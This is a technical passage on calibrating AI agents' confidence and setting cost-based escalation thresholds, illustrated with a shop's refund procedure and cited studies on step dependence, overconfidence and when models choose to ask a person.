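A monitor can also predict failure just by counting steps, since agents that are stuck tend to keep going. In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues used this as a baseline for stated confidence. To score both, they introduced trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which applies ECE to forecasts made at several points during each run and compares every forecast with the final result:

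TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ n) × |success rate in group m − average confidence in group m|

Here n is the total number of forecasts and nₘ is the number in group m. The agents stated a probability of final success at every step. The step counter was a logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted to labelled runs, with the number of steps passed as its only input. The tasks were HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

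| Model and task | Runs | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step counter | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, where failing runs often continued to the 50-step limit, the step counter predicted success much better than stated confidence did. Llama's confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the difference between the two predictors was too small to tell which was better. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA runs averaged only 2.7 steps, and the step counter did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better, although it was very overconfident,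 with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

Lin and colleagues then recalibrated the stated numbers using labelled runs. For Llama, this cut the TC-ECE to below 0.001, but the AUROC rose only to 0.498. The recalibration had given almost every forecast the same value, the average success rate. Like Score B, the forecasts were now almost perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate.

A good TC-ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the refund plan has a confidence of 0.80 both after the order lookup and just before payment, with equal numbers of runs at each point. If 90% of the runs with that score after the lookup succeed, but only 70% of those with that score before payment succeed, the pooled success rate is 80% and the error appears to be zero. The shop would then expect two in ten runs with that score before payment to fail, when three actually would.

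Similarly, in the tests on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B was 17 percentage points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. All four combinations of model and task were overconfident late in the run. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the gap at each step with its sign to find such errors. For the refund procedure, the shop should at least calibrate separately before the payment step.

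In the late stages of ALFWorld runs, confidence in individual steps was too low while the forecast for the whole run was too high, so correcting one would not correct the other. The next section explains the algebra for combining confidence in separate steps into confidence in a plan.

### What labelled outcomes add

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report clear gains from Holistic Trajectory Calibration. They tested it on eight benchmarks, which range from factual questions (SimpleQA) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

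| Benchmark | ECE, stated number | ECE, calibrated run | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, calibrated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved far more than ranking, especially on HLE. Agents had been very overconfident on that benchmark, where they got most questions wrong, and a model fitted to labelled runs could correct most of the overconfidence by lowering every score. The ranking gains on the other two benchmarks are more useful for a gate, though at an AUROC of 0.75 a failed run still scores higher than a successful one in a quarter of such pairs.

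With only 100 to 400 labelled runs, the logistic regression made smaller and steadier errors than neural networks did. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, a similar task, it did as well as a version trained on HotpotQA. But when they trained it on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, the ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 after training on HLE. The AUROC was the same either way. A shop that used a model trained on other tasks might still get a useful ranking, but would have to recalibrate the scores on its own refunds.

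Hathidara reports that, after training on recorded runs, the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text adventure games, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on a simulated shopping site. In all three environments, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

However, a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same three. Hathidara therefore separated the sources of the gain. A pooled AUROC can be high because the confidence is higher on easy tasks, because it rises towards the end of successful runs, or because it distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

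Differences in task difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose the shop handles 100 refund requests for broken kettles, 98 of them successfully, and 100 for split payments, 60 of them successfully. If every kettle request gets a confidence of 0.95 and every split payment gets 0.60, the pooled AUROC is 0.79. Within each group it is 0.50, because successes and failures get the same score. The shop would do just as well with a rule that sends every split payment to a fallback.

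Hathidara trained the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld and used its first three steps to measure separately how well success could be ranked across different tasks and across attempts at the same task. For different tasks, the AUROC was 0.83 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it, depending on the version of the reward. For attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no reliable improvement. In the text adventure games, the ranking of attempts at the same task did improve, by 0.07 over the first three steps.

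Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because the agent learned to report low confidence, which matched its low success rate. Average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. The training also made the confidence more useful without reducing task success. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with about 20% for all attempts.

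### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing calibration in one study with discrimination in another. Labels reliably fix calibration. Kaddour and colleagues used them to nearly eliminate GPT's calibration error, as did Zhang and colleagues on HLE. Lin and colleagues needed only 25 labelled HotpotQA runs to improve calibration in about three quarters of their trials, and 200 to improve it in almost all of them. More labels didn't improve discrimination, because rescaling a score adds no information about a run.

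Timing explains why the deep-research agents did so much better at the end, but not why the estimates for finished patches were poor. The more likely reason for the poor estimates is that the reviewers had less evidence. A research agent can check a name against the clues in the question, and an agent at the command line sees what its commands return. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had to judge a patch without running it, so a plausible but wrong patch looked much like a correct one.

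Difficulty also varies more in some sets of tasks than in others. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld test, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 97% of runs on the easiest type of chore and 14% on the hardest. A confidence score based only on the type of chore would rank those runs well. Most refund requests are alike, so the same method would probably have a lower AUROC on them, even if it distinguished between similar tasks just as well.

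### What carries over to refunds

The closest public tests to the refund procedure use simulated customer service, and their results are mixed. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on labelled runs from τ-bench, using features such as a run's length and how its steps depended on each other. No predictor reached an AUROC of 0.70 across 660 runs, even when given the finished run. *TRACER* (2026), which combines signals from each step of a conversation, beat the strongest alternative on a later version of τ-bench by 4.7 to 37.1% in relative AUROC, depending on the model and the type of customer service. Cho and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.941 in customer service for a telephone company.

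CatchBench also shows how run length can inflate a predictor's score. On 376 software repairs, where failed runs tended to be shorter, a predictor that used only the size of the run so far scored 0.79 a quarter of the way through. That point was calculated from the run's eventual length, which isn't available to a live monitor. The size at that point reveals how long the run will be, so we can't expect a gate to score as well on live runs.

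In runs as short as the five-step refund, the number of steps is almost no help in predicting success. Stated confidence may add more to the prediction in such runs, as it did for Gemini on HotpotQA.

Ye and colleagues' test comes closest to a single step such as issuing the refund, because it scored each call before it ran. On requests that offered the model one function, refusing the least certain 30% of calls raised accuracy from just under 92% to 96%. If the refund plan made errors at those rates, and a deliberating agent handled the refused requests without mistakes, running the plan without a gate would produce about 80 wrong refunds a day, costing $3,200. With a gate, the 700 automatic runs would include 28 wrong refunds, costing $1,120, and the agent would cost $150. The total of $1,270 is well below $3,200, but sending every request to the agent would cost only $500.

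The same signal is more useful when the plan is already reliable. If the plan got 2% of refunds wrong and the gate again halved the error rate, seven wrong refunds and 300 agent runs would cost $430 a day, which is less than the agent alone would cost and less than the $800 for the ungated plan. It is uncertain whether the gate would still halve the errors, because Ye and colleagues tested small models on isolated calls, and a plan that rarely fails may fail in ways that are harder to detect.

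None of these studies tested a learned plan that ordinary code executes. Such a plan produces no token probabilities at most steps, so Holistic Trajectory Calibration would have little input. The shop would have to predict success from the request, the order record and the results of each tool call. Mao (2026) states in *Thesis Proposal* that no existing work models how confidence varies with the type of action, such as a lookup or a payment. Oh and colleagues could score confidence only against the result of the whole conversation, because their customer-service benchmark doesn't label individual turns.

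A shop with 1,000 requests a day could collect its own labels, but it would find few failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) excludes telephone-company tasks from its tests of failure prediction because modern agents' performance on them is already near the maximum. About a third of Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs failed, so 200 labelled runs contained nearly 70 failures. If 2% of the shop's refunds went wrong, it would have to check about 3,400 refunds to find as many, which would cost $13,600 at $4 each.

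Software could check many of those refunds more cheaply by comparing the amount paid with the order record. But the plan could make the same comparison before paying, which would leave the confidence score to catch only the errors that the comparison misses. The shop will usually need people to label those errors.

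## Why is confidence in each step not confidence in the whole plan?

Suppose the shop checks 1,000 refund runs and finds that each of the five steps was correct in 980 of them. Multiplying the five rates gives 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, which would mean 96 failed runs. The true number could be anywhere from 20 to 100, because the rates don't show how many mistakes happened in the same runs.

Each of the five steps went wrong in 20 of the day's 1,000 runs, and a run fails if any step goes wrong. At least 20 runs must therefore have failed, so the plan's success rate is at most 0.98. It reaches 0.98 if all five steps went wrong in the same 20 runs. The rate is lowest if no run went wrong more than once, because the 5 × 20 = 100 mistakes then caused 100 failures, for a success rate of 0.90. At $40 for each failed run, the shop could be losing between $800 and $4,000 a day.

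The product lies near the bottom of this range because rare, independent mistakes seldom coincide, so nearly every one spoils a different run.

### The same step rates with different results

Even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, multiplying those confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole plan succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this in their survey with an example of two agents that each flip a fair coin before a two-step task. The first agent gets both steps right on heads and both wrong on tails. The second gets the first step right only on heads and the second step right only on tails. For both agents, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25 in both cases, but the first agent completes the task half the time and the second never does.

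For two steps, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates. For the coin agents, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and zero when ρ is −1. For two refund steps at 0.98, it gives 0.9604 + 0.0196ρ. A correlation of 0.5 raises the result to about 0.970. The lowest possible result is 0.96, when ρ is about −0.02, so dependence between two reliable steps can raise the chance that both succeed much more than it can lower it.

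With more than two steps, knowing each step's success rate and the correlation between each pair isn't enough to work out how often the whole plan succeeds. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, independently, and a third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet all three succeed together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent. If the third step instead succeeds exactly when the first two differ, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three never succeed together.

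The two-step formula shows that positively correlated errors make a plan succeed more often than the product predicts. Correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run but leaves the average unchanged, so with two steps the errors fall in fewer runs and more runs have none. An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that such correlation makes long runs succeed less often than the product predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) correctly notes that this kind of dependence raises the chance of an error-free run. In the reasoning traces it examined, models made an error 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. The extra errors mostly occur in runs that an earlier error has already spoiled.

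### Counting only the runs that are still correct

One product is always exact, whatever the dependence:

P(run succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

T is the number of steps, and q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The step's hazard is 1 − q_t, the chance that it fails given those earlier successes. Suppose some of the shop's mistakes occur together, because a wrong order record often leads to a wrong eligibility decision and a wrong amount.

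| Step | Runs with no earlier mistake | First mistake at this step | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Check eligibility | 980 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Compute the amount | 972 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Issue the refund | 966 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Send the confirmation | 962 | 2 | 0.2% |

Each step still goes wrong in 20 runs overall, but most of the later mistakes happen in runs that had already failed. Multiplying the five values of q gives exactly 0.96, because 960 of the 1,000 runs end without a mistake.

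A gate often can't distinguish runs that are still correct from runs with an earlier mistake. Of the 966 runs that reach the payment step with no earlier mistake, 99.4% succeed. But if no check has caught the other 34, all 1,000 runs look sound at the gate and 96.0% of them will succeed, so 96.0% is the right figure to use before paying.

Hazards are also hard to estimate late in a long procedure, because only the runs that are still correct provide evidence. With a hazard of 5% at every step, about 81 of 1,000 runs would reach step 50 without a mistake, and the standard error of the estimated hazard would be 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 at the first step. In the refund procedure, the estimate is uncertain because there were few failures. Two first mistakes in 962 runs are compatible with a true hazard from about 0.03% to 0.75%.

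A falling hazard, like the one in the table, doesn't prove that later steps are safer. Suppose 900 of the shop's requests never fail and the other 100, the difficult ones, have a 20% chance of failing at every step. The overall hazard falls from 2.0% at the first step to 0.9% at the fifth only because many of the difficult requests have already failed. A shop that relaxed its gate near the end because the later steps looked safer would be mistaken, since any difficult request that got that far would still have a 20% chance of failing at each step.

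The same problem arises in research on how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explained the decline with a constant hazard, or rate of failure, for each minute the task would take a person. Ord later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curves. Repeated runs of the same task can help if the runs are independent and some other assumptions hold. Zhao applied this method to runs published by METR, which evaluates AI models, and found no model whose hazard clearly fell.

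### When a run can repair a mistake

So far we have assumed that a single wrong step fails the whole run, but a retry can sometimes prevent that. Suppose the order lookup fails 2% of the time because of brief outages that the program can detect. If a second attempt fails independently at the same rate, both attempts fail only 0.04% of the time. But if the lookup fails because two orders match and the program picks the wrong one, it will probably pick the same one again.

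In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a simple model with illustrative rates to show how much repair could matter. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related model to real traces, in which a run ends in either success or fatal failure. It defines reliability as the chance of succeeding within a given number of steps, so a run can take a detour and still count as a success.

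Measured recovery rates vary widely. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), agents controlling robots recovered from 76.2% of their first failed actions by the end of the episode. *UndoBench* (2026) introduced faults into tasks that agents could otherwise complete, and the agents recovered in 46.7% of cases. Plain retries worked in 42.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for idempotent retries, which are designed so that repeating a call doesn't repeat its effect. Success was much rarer in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, where only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's succeeded after a first step that took the agent further from its goal. The agents made up the lost ground in about 60% of these runs, but usually failed anyway. When they made that first error, their stated confidence in the action averaged about 0.85.

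Agents may fail to correct a mistake even when the run contains evidence of it. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so these figures don't show how often agents recover overall.

The definition of a correct step matters as well. Suppose the lookup finds the right order but returns an outdated record that hides an earlier refund. The step has met its own goal, but the plan will now issue a second refund. Lin and colleagues describe counting a step as successful only if the run can still succeed after it. Multiplying together one minus each step's hazard then gives the run's success rate even when agents repair mistakes, because a repairable mistake no longer counts as a failure. But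 nobody can observe this label during the run, and estimating it is as hard as predicting whether the run will succeed. Hathidara avoids step labels, arguing that several actions may be correct at each point of a long task and that only the final result is a clear label. A refund has fewer valid paths, so its steps are easier to label.

### How strongly steps depend on each other

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistake. They could measure it directly in ALFWorld because its planner can calculate the shortest remaining route to the goal. They compared repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty between games wouldn't create a correlation by themselves.

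| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't lengthen the remaining route | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It makes strict progress towards the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The first definition gave a barely detectable correlation for Qwen and no correlation clearly above zero for Llama. The stricter definitions gave clear positive correlations for both. The Llama results exclude three of 16 batches because the planner took too long.

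Small correlations can still matter over many steps. Using Qwen's runs and the first definition, the product of the step rates was 0.490 at 20 steps, but the measured share of runs without a mistake was 0.622. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Lin and colleagues derive the gap between a step's hazard-based rate q and its ordinary success rate p:

q − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) ÷ R)

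R is the share of runs with no mistake before this step, and ρ is now the correlation in the table. The last factor is 0.2 when 96% of runs are still correct, 1 when half are, and 3 when a tenth are. The same correlation therefore has a much larger effect in a long, unreliable procedure than in a five-step refund.

A second test used chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics or trivia. Qwen2.5-32B answered 150 chains in each of four conditions. Errors were detectably correlated in only one condition, mathematics questions answered in the same conversation, where the correlation was 0.089. Multiplying the measured success rates of the steps gave an expected success rate of 37.2% for those chains, and 42.0% succeeded. This is weak evidence, because one positive result in four could be chance. The questions also didn't build on each other, whereas an agent's later steps usually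 need its earlier results.

Overconfidence caused about ten times as much error as dependence between steps. The model's stated confidences for the same chains multiplied to an average of 0.840, double the true success rate. The shop would also overestimate its success rate if it had 0.995 confidence in refund steps that were right 98% of the time. An error of 1.5 percentage points in each step would grow to about seven points in the product.

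Controlled experiments suggest that errors at different steps are dependent partly because one mistake makes later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of numbers and a plan for adding them, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. In *Capable but Unreliable*, a study of tool use, Lee (2026) found that after an agent called a tool that most successful runs didn't use, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be another such call. These calls weren't always wrong. A learned plan that runs as ordinary code doesn't become more error-prone in this way after a mistake, but it still passes a wrong order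 record on to every later step.

The largest gap comes from a test closer to the shop's work. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in a simulated company's software. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks predicted that 41.4% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. The grading explains part of the gap, because it checked only the final task and the earlier results that task depended on. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls, so many probably skipped work that the multiplied prediction had included. The shop's definition of success includes every required step, so it can't be so lenient.

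### What a gate should calibrate

Other ways of combining step confidences have the same weakness as the product. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three: taking the last confidence, the lowest, or the average. For five steps at 0.98 each, all three give 0.98, which is correct only if the steps all fail in the same runs.

The product can still be useful for ranking runs. On ALFWorld, it had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama, much better than the models' stated confidence in the whole run. But the step counter from the previous section did at least as well, and the product also tends to fall as a run gets longer. In a refund procedure that always has five steps, it would lose the advantage of tracking run length.

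For a short, fixed procedure, it is simpler to calibrate whole runs directly. If the shop checks 1,000 complete runs and finds 40 failures, the failure rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 5.4%. This needs one label per run and no assumptions about dependence or repair. The step confidences can still serve as inputs to the whole-run estimate. In the chained-question test, multiplying them gave a calibration error of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the condition. A logistic regression fitted to labelled chains, using summaries such as the lowest and average confidence, reduced the error to between 0.04 and 0.18.

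Setting a confidence threshold for each step doesn't determine the error rate of runs that pass every threshold. Suppose a shop tests five step thresholds on 1,000 runs that it allows to finish. Each threshold rejects a different 60 runs and passes 940, of which 2%, or about 19, are wrong at that step. Together, the five thresholds would pass 700 runs. If all the mistakes are in runs that another threshold rejects, none of the 700 is wrong. If each mistake is in a different run among the 700, about 94 are wrong, or 13%. To find the actual rate, the shop has to check runs that passed all five thresholds, and check again whenever it changes one of them.

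## How high should the confidence threshold be?

The first section assumed a threshold of 0.90 for the refund gate. That figure follows from the shop's costs of $40 for a wrong refund and $4 for a human review, as long as the confidence is a calibrated probability that the whole run will succeed.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

When the plan runs on a request with confidence p, it gets the refund wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is $40 × (1 − p). A review costs $4 whatever the confidence. We'll assume here that reviewers are always right, which a later section drops. The gate should escalate when the review is cheaper:

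4 < 40 × (1 − p), or p < 1 − 4/40 = 0.90

In general, the threshold is 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). The cracked kettle, at 0.97 confidence, had an expected error cost of $1.20, which is less than the $4 cost of a review. "The blue one", at 0.55, had an expected error cost of $18, which is more than a review costs. At exactly 0.90, the two costs are equal. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the formula gives the only threshold that minimizes the expected cost.

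The rule derives from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern-recognition programs that may refuse to classify an input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and λ for a refusal, the program should refuse when its most likely label has a probability below 1 − λ. For the shop, λ is 4/40, or 0.1.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, which can differ between requests. If a mistake on a television costs the shop $400, the threshold is 0.99. If a mistake on a phone case costs $8, it is 0.50. When a mistake would cost less than $4, a $4 review is never worth paying for. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a threshold is an economic quantity, which a system must be able to update as the stakes change. The refund gate can do this by calculating a threshold from each order's value.

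### What a biased confidence costs

Suppose the shop's confidence is five points too high on every request. A gate set at 0.90 then lets through every request whose true chance of success is at least 0.85, so the bias lowers the effective threshold by five points. Requests with a true chance between 0.85 and 0.90 run automatically at an expected cost of $4 to $6 each, although a review would cost $4.

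If the confidence is five points too low, the effective threshold rises to 0.95. The shop then pays $4 to review requests whose expected error cost is only $2 to $4. If 100 requests a day fall evenly within the affected range, either bias wastes about $100 a day. Doubling the bias roughly quadruples the waste, because it affects twice as many requests and doubles the average loss on each.

The shop could correct a constant bias by subtracting it from every score, but the bias may differ between kinds of decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The shop could likewise set one threshold for approving refunds and another for declining them.

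### Adding the deliberating agent

The shop can also send a request to the deliberating agent, for $0.50 a run. Suppose the agent gets 95% of refunds right. Its expected cost is then $0.50 + 0.05 × $40 = $2.50. The plan is cheaper only if $40 × (1 − p) is less than $2.50, so its confidence p must be above 0.9375.

The cheaper fallback therefore raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.9375. Requests with a confidence between those values are now worth sending to the agent, although they were not worth $4 of a reviewer's time.

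If the agent's accuracy is a, a human is cheaper than the agent when 4 < 0.50 + 40 × (1 − a), which means a is below 0.9125. An agent that was right 95% of the time on every kind of request would leave nothing for the human to do. Its accuracy probably varies, though, so the best choice can differ from request to request, as in these invented cases:

| Request | Plan's confidence | Agent's accuracy | Cost of plan | Cost of agent | Cost of human |
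|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle | 0.97 | 0.98 | **$1.20** | $1.30 | $4.00 |
| Return near the deadline | 0.92 | 0.95 | $3.20 | **$2.50** | $4.00 |
| Split payment | 0.55 | 0.93 | $18.00 | **$3.30** | $4.00 |
| Late parcel with no policy | 0.50 | 0.80 | $20.00 | $8.50 | **$4.00** |

The plan can be slightly less accurate than the agent and still be the better choice, because avoiding the $0.50 fee makes up for an extra 1.25 percentage points of error (0.50/40 = 0.0125). The plan should therefore handle the kettle, even though the agent would be right more often.

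The daily costs in earlier sections counted only the agent's fee. If the agent is 95% accurate, using it for all 1,000 requests would cost $2,500 a day, including $2,000 for 50 wrong refunds. A plan that got 2% wrong would cost $800. The agent is worth using on requests where the plan is unusually likely to fail, provided the agent doesn't fail on the same ones.

### Two thresholds for one decision

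So far, the gate has checked whether one proposed action is right. Other decisions are between two possible actions, and choosing the wrong one does more harm in one case than in the other. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives an example from Mozilla, which develops Firefox. When an automated test fails there, either a recent code change has broken something (a regression) or the test has failed for no lasting reason (an intermittent failure).

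Let b be the probability of a regression. Marking the failure as intermittent costs two hours of a developer's time if it was really a regression, so its expected cost is 2b hours. Removing the change costs an hour if the change was harmless, so its expected cost is 1 − b hours. Asking a person costs a quarter of an hour either way. Once rerunning the test is no longer worth its price, the cheapest action depends on two thresholds:

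- below 0.125, mark the failure as intermittent, because 2b < 0.25
- from 0.125 to 0.75, ask a person
- above 0.75, remove the change, because 1 − b < 0.25

Without a person to ask, the system would switch from one action to the other at b = 1/3, where either action would lose an expected 40 minutes. Asking a person at that point saves 25 minutes.

The refund gate could also use two thresholds. If wrongly declining a refund costs the shop $80 in lost business, the gate should approve automatically when the probability that the refund is due exceeds 0.90, decline automatically when it is below 4/80 = 0.05, and send the rest to a reviewer.

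An error in the estimated probability matters only if it moves a case across a threshold. If Mozilla's system estimates 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5, a person reviews the case either way. If it estimates 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7, it removes a change that a person should have reviewed, and the expected time lost rises from 15 minutes to 18. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule, which depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on.

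Vatsa and Eiers found such an error in their own system. Of the 71 failures it rated most likely to be regressions, 51 (72%) were. That is below the 75% at which removing a change becomes worth the cost, although with only 71 cases the true rate could plausibly be 75%. After they calibrated the system, its cost on a later set of 169 failures fell from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure. A simple rule that reran each test once and then asked a person cost $13.23 per failure, which was not significantly different.

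The shop should therefore concentrate its checks on refunds near the threshold, and even there it doesn't need a very precise estimate. Measuring a success rate of about 90% to within two points takes roughly 860 checked refunds, which would cost $3,440. A two-point error at the threshold wastes at most $0.80 per affected request, so the checks would pay for themselves only after more than 4,000 such requests.

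### Choosing a threshold when the costs are unknown

A shop may not know what a wrong refund costs it, especially if some of the damage is to its reputation. It can still plot the error rate of automatic runs against the automation rate, which researchers call a risk–coverage curve. To draw one, the shop lets past runs finish, has people check them, and then calculates both rates at every possible threshold. Score A from the first section gives these points:

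| Threshold | Automation rate | Wrong automatic runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 70% | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.91 | 90% | 1 of 9 | 11.1% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 20% |

With ten runs, one mistake moves the error rate by more than ten points, so a real curve needs far more data. Even then, the error rate on new requests may differ from the one on the curve. The next section explains what statistical guarantees are possible for the error rate on new requests.

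The number of available reviewers may determine the threshold. If the shop has five hours of review time a day, it can check 100 requests, so it should set the threshold to escalate the least certain 10%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes Pietraszek's formal version of this approach, which minimizes a weighted cost of errors while keeping the share of refused cases below a limit.

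A manager can also use the curve to work out what it costs to prevent one more error. Suppose that raising the threshold would send 20 more requests a day to reviewers and prevent one wrong refund. The shop would pay 20 × $4 = $80 to prevent that mistake, and the manager can judge whether that is worthwhile without knowing exactly what a wrong refund costs. If it costs the assumed $40, the shop should stop raising the threshold once ten more reviews prevent only one error.

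This works because of a relationship Chow found. If the curve plots wrong automatic runs, as a share of all requests, against the share escalated, its steepness at any point equals the cost ratio λ for which that point is best. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives the same relationship for measurements in quantum physics.

### Leaving the threshold to the model

Many agents have no separate gate, and the language model itself decides whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make this decision. They used records of human decisions in four areas: whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers found Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. They used a fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas, as an extra check.

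Each model first predicted the human decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a measured accuracy for cases of that kind, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio for which it would be best.

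| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching ratio of error cost to review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. A model's size did not predict its caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the refund shop, where the cost ratio is 10, GPT-5-nano would come close to the right threshold by luck, while GPT-5-mini would often pay refunds that were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

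DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate of escalation. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that a model uses its own estimate the same way it uses a figure in the prompt. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it was as much as 38 points underconfident on some loans and 27 points overconfident on some Wikipedia comments, so adding or subtracting a constant would not have corrected its estimates.

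Telling a model the penalties for wrong answers and for escalating helped, mainly when it could also reason before deciding. The prompt in this test set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often two of the models chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
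| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in essentially 100% of cases, including cases about films, which were not in its training data. When the prompt no longer gave the accuracy, its success rate fell to about 84% on the two sets of decisions they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%.

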